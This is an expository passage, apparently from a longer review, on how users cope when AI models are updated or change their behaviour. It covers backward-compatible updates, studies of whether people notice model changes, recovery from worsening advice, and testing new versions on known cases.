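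A developer can also alter a model's instructions or settings without changing the model itself. For example, a chatbot's developer can rewrite the text that the model receives before each conversation. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, protested in early 2023 after updates altered how it talked to them. A user can't tell from the conversations alone whether a developer has replaced a model or changed its instructions.

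Stored memory can change the answers too. A language model responds to everything in its context, which includes earlier messages and sometimes notes saved from previous conversations. The same question may therefore get a different answer next week even if the developer has changed nothing. In terms of the first section, the state has changed but the dynamics have not, although a user who has forgotten what the memory contains may not be able to tell which changed.

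Finally, a model can keep learning from use, so its parameters drift as the decoders' weights did in the muscle experiments. If a developer instead collects conversations and trains the next version on them, the effects of that learning reach users all at once, when the new version replaces the old one. A language model can be nonstationary for its user without learning continuously, because new versions and rewritten instructions also change how it behaves.

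### How a better model can make a team worse

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them alone, without error. An update then fixes 15 of those 20 cases but breaks 5 of the 80.

| | Before the update | Just after | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Cases the user leaves to the AI | 80 | 80 | 90 |
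| Cases the user handles alone | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cases the team gets right | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The 5 new errors make the team's result worse because the user still trusts the AI on those cases, and the 15 repairs don't make up for them because the user was already getting those cases right. Even after the user relearns when to trust the AI, the team is no more accurate than before, but the user has only half as many cases to handle.

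The user can see the new errors in the AI's work but may never discover the repairs, because they are in cases the user no longer leaves to the AI. People in the button experiments missed an option's improvement for the same reason. A user who discovers only the errors will handle 25 cases alone, which is more work than before the update.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that developers should judge an update by how well it fits what users have already learned. In their experiment, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. They describe the experiment more briefly in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*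 (2019).

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so always accepting its labels would also have earned nothing on average.

After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. In one group, Marvin now made mistakes on only some of the objects it had previously got wrong, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and the team's performance improved. In another, Marvin began to mislabel objects it had previously labelled correctly. That team did worse than it would have without the update, because the workers had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

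With the same payments, the user in the worked case earns 320 cents per 100 cases before the update, 220 just after it and 360 after relearning. Compared with earnings before the update, the user therefore loses 100 cents on every 100 cases until relearning and gains 40 on every 100 afterwards. The user needs 250 cases after relearning to make up for each 100 handled unaware of the change. If the developer replaces the model again before then, the user may never recover the loss.

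### Backward compatibility and its cost

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers with many users can't track what each of them trusts, so the researchers also propose a general score:

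compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the worked case this is 75/80, or 0.94. The team still loses 5 points because the user relies on the AI in all 80 cases.

The score also doesn't show whether users could learn to recognise the new errors. If the 5 broken cases are all invoices in a foreign currency, the user can start checking those. If the cases have nothing visible in common, the user must either check every answer or accept the errors.

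Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version performed better every time, but its compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that it also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a very large update, so routine updates may cause fewer new errors.

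Developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

Here the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and λ sets how much compatibility matters. In a simplified example where each error adds 1 to the loss, the update in the worked case leaves 5 old errors and adds 5 new ones, for a total loss of 10 + 5λ. Another update might fix only 8 of the 20 errors but add none, for a loss of 12. If λ is above 0.4, training favours the second update, which is 88 per cent accurate instead of 90 but keeps the team at 100 per cent without any relearning.

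In the researchers' tests, making an update somewhat more compatible usually reduced accuracy only slightly, while making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy much more. The loss is harder to justify for new users, who have no old habits to protect, and for people who accept every answer. Someone who accepts every answer would get 90 cases right with the more accurate update and 88 with the compatible one.

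### Changes that people don't notice

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice when a developer changes a model without telling them. They had 252 participants search for other photographs of the people in American Civil War portraits. Each of eight searches randomly used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. The newer model was more accurate and returned 20 possible matches on average, compared with 378 for the older one.

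After each search, participants compared the model with the one in the previous search. In 48.9 per cent of comparisons, they were right about whether it had changed. They correctly reported 57 per cent of the changes, but also reported a change in 62 per cent of comparisons where the model was the same. The screen showed how many results each search had returned, but the difference between the two numbers had no reliable effect on their answers. They relied mainly on how accurate each model had seemed.

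The task made detection hard. Most searches used a new portrait, so participants had to separate the effect of the model from that of the photograph. The model also changed after about half of the searches, which left little time to learn how either model behaved. Someone who has used the same model every day for a year might do better.

Participants also rated the newer model as more accurate (34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100) and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. This resembles the tracking experiments, in which people adjusted to a new gain without being aware of it. But the shorter searches don't show that participants had learned anything about the model, because a shorter list of results could save time by itself.

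Participants identified 63 per cent of the correct matches in the results with the newer model and 56 per cent with the older one, which Mohanty and colleagues call a marginal improvement. But these figures leave out matches that the model failed to retrieve. In a separate benchmark, the newer model retrieved 76 per cent of all matches and the older one 54 per cent. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that people would find about 48 per cent of all matches with the newer model and 30 per cent with the older. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different tests, but it suggests that users can gain a lot from an update without noticing.

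### When the advice gets worse

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the chess study, the AI's advice got worse partway through. Average performance fell from 0.696 to 0.208, then rose to 0.328 within ten trials. The data cover only those ten trials after the change, so they can't show how long a full adjustment would take.

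Even a player who adjusts perfectly may not return to their earlier score. Suppose a player scores 0.5 alone, 0.7 with good advice and 0.2 when following bad advice. If the advice turns bad and the player keeps following it, their score falls by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from losing the good advice and 0.3 from following the bad advice. Only the 0.3 is a failure to adapt. Liu counts people as recovered when they return to 90 per cent of their earlier performance, which for this player is 0.63. The player could get back to 0.5 by ignoring the AI but would never count as recovered.

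Distrusting all advice is not a good solution either. In a study of judgements about art, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

How quickly people change their reliance on an AI depends partly on how they revise their expectations of it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67 per cent of cases, they gave the same estimate as before.

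When participants changed their estimates, the changes were about as large as those of a statistical benchmark. Across all answers, including unchanged ones, the changes were only half as large. People may revise their beliefs in occasional steps, but Biswas and colleagues warn that participants may also have rounded their answers or not bothered to report small changes. Looking only at the estimates that changed also makes people seem more responsive than they are.

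The benchmark gives each person's initial expectation the weight of a certain number of past answers:

new estimate = (S × p + correct answers) / (S + all new answers)

Here p is the initial expectation and S is its weight. Someone who expects 80 per cent accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of 10 answers should lower it to 73 per cent after one error. If the expectation has the weight of 100 answers, it should fall only to 79 per cent. Like the plain average in the section on noise, this benchmark gives too much weight to old experience after a change.

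In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the assistant instead adapts to the user's trust, which users rated from 0 to 10 after each decision. The paper reports less over-reliance and under-reliance. An assistant that responds to trust could also steer its users, as the machines in the previous section did, so its effect depends on its designers' goals.

### What co-learning studies have measured

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews research on people and intelligent agents that adapt to each other. It lists 77 papers published before January 2024, more than half of them from 2020 or later. In most, both the person and the agent adapt. The tasks include carrying a table with a robot, directing a robot waiter and guiding a marble through a maze.

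The review's table lists the ideas each study used, most often trust, decision-making, mental models and performance. It has no column for how quickly people noticed that the agent had changed or how long their adaptation lasted. Those measurements would allow a comparison with the tracking experiments.

The studies also differ greatly in size. The marble experiment had 2 participants, the waiter experiments had between 10 and 37, and one study of human-robot teamwork had 170. Some entries don't involve people and agents learning together. For example, the table lists De Santis's work on body-machine interfaces as two-way adaptation with a sample of ten, but those ten people only supplied recorded movements for a simulation. Researchers therefore know less about how people respond to a machine that is learning than the number of papers suggests.

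### What carries over from tracking and microworlds

The response times from tracking tasks probably don't apply to language models. In a tracking task, the operator sees the result of each movement almost immediately, and a change in the gain affects every movement. A language model has no single gain to re-estimate. An update might improve its translations, leave its arithmetic unchanged and make its legal summaries worse, so a user who only checks translations wouldn't notice that the summaries had become worse.

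Suppose one in 20 of a user's requests is for a legal summary, the new version of a model gets all of these wrong, and the user checks one answer in ten. On average, the user will discover the first error after 200 requests. At ten requests a day, that is 20 days, compared with 2 days for a user who checks everything. Some errors appear even later. A mistake in a contract may cause trouble only after a year, when the developer has replaced the model several times and the user can no longer tell which version was responsible.

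A user who asks for an answer and then checks it is also more like a pilot monitoring an autopilot than one flying by hand. The user can't feel a change in the effort needed to get the right response, although having to rephrase requests more often might be a similar cue.

The microworld research transfers better. Cañas and colleagues claimed that a change hurts people who fail to adapt only if it affects their current strategy. The Marvin experiment supports this claim, and its researchers defined compatible and incompatible updates in advance, so they didn't have to decide afterwards which changes were relevant. Both updates raised Marvin's accuracy by the same amount, but only the incompatible one, which broke the workers' rule for when to trust Marvin, hurt the team's performance. A worker who had checked every label instead of relying on that rule would have lost nothing under either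 update.

### Notices, demonstrations and tests

Users of AI models have some advantages over pilots. They may receive a notice of the change, and they can ask the model about it or test it on questions they have already answered. Such a test takes little more than time, whereas a pilot who tests an aircraft's controls disturbs its flight.

As with the failing strategy in an earlier section, a user needs less evidence to detect a change after a credible notice of it, and the reduction is larger when each answer provides little evidence. If a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, a user who initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a fall would need to check roughly 150 answers to be 90 per cent sure of it. If a notice raised that initial estimate to 50 per cent, about 50 answers would be enough.

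The evidence on notices is limited. In a second study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website knew a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one. Over two weeks they preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Two thought the old model was slower, though the models took the same time, and another suspected the new one was reading text on the photographs. Every participant knew about the new model, so the study can't show what difference the announcement made.

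*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared telling people about an agent's update with showing it to them. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the computer picked the ready-made policy that agreed best with the participant. One group received only a text notice, and the agent updated automatically. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them.

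Some participants saw the two policies on the board they had just corrected, which is much like testing a new model on a familiar question. When an update failed to improve the agent's average score over 18 boards, these participants chose correctly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for participants who saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

Despite the low figure, participants may have judged correctly what they saw rather than believed whatever the computer showed them, because an update can be better on the familiar board and worse on the other 17. They were better than the other group at recognising updates that helped on the familiar board, with 90 per cent correct against 78.

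The experiment provides less evidence about notices. Participants who received only a notice ended up with a worse agent than those who saw the most revealing board, but they could not reject updates. A fair test would let them do so too. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and colleagues as evidence that a simple notice can help restore trust after failures, but restoring trust is useful only if the update has fixed the problem.

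Testing a model is a more reliable way to find out what has changed than asking it. A language model can describe an update accurately only if its training data or context contains information about the update. Otherwise, it may give a plausible but wrong description.

Testing on known cases can work well if the user has enough of them. In the worked example, the update broke one in 16 of the cases that the old version got right. Twenty such cases, chosen at random, would reveal at least one new error 72 per cent of the time, and 50 would do so 96 per cent of the time. A user whose known cases all come from one task could test hundreds and still miss an error in another. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a single wrong answer may be random variation, so the user should repeat the question before attributing the error to the update.

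Developers can more easily find the most revealing cases, because they can run both versions on thousands of requests and pick out those where the answers differ. Solomon and colleagues could choose the best board because they knew the score that participants were trying to maximise. A developer rarely knows exactly what a language model's user is trying to achieve, but could show the user pairs of differing answers on the kinds of tasks they do and let them decide which version is better.
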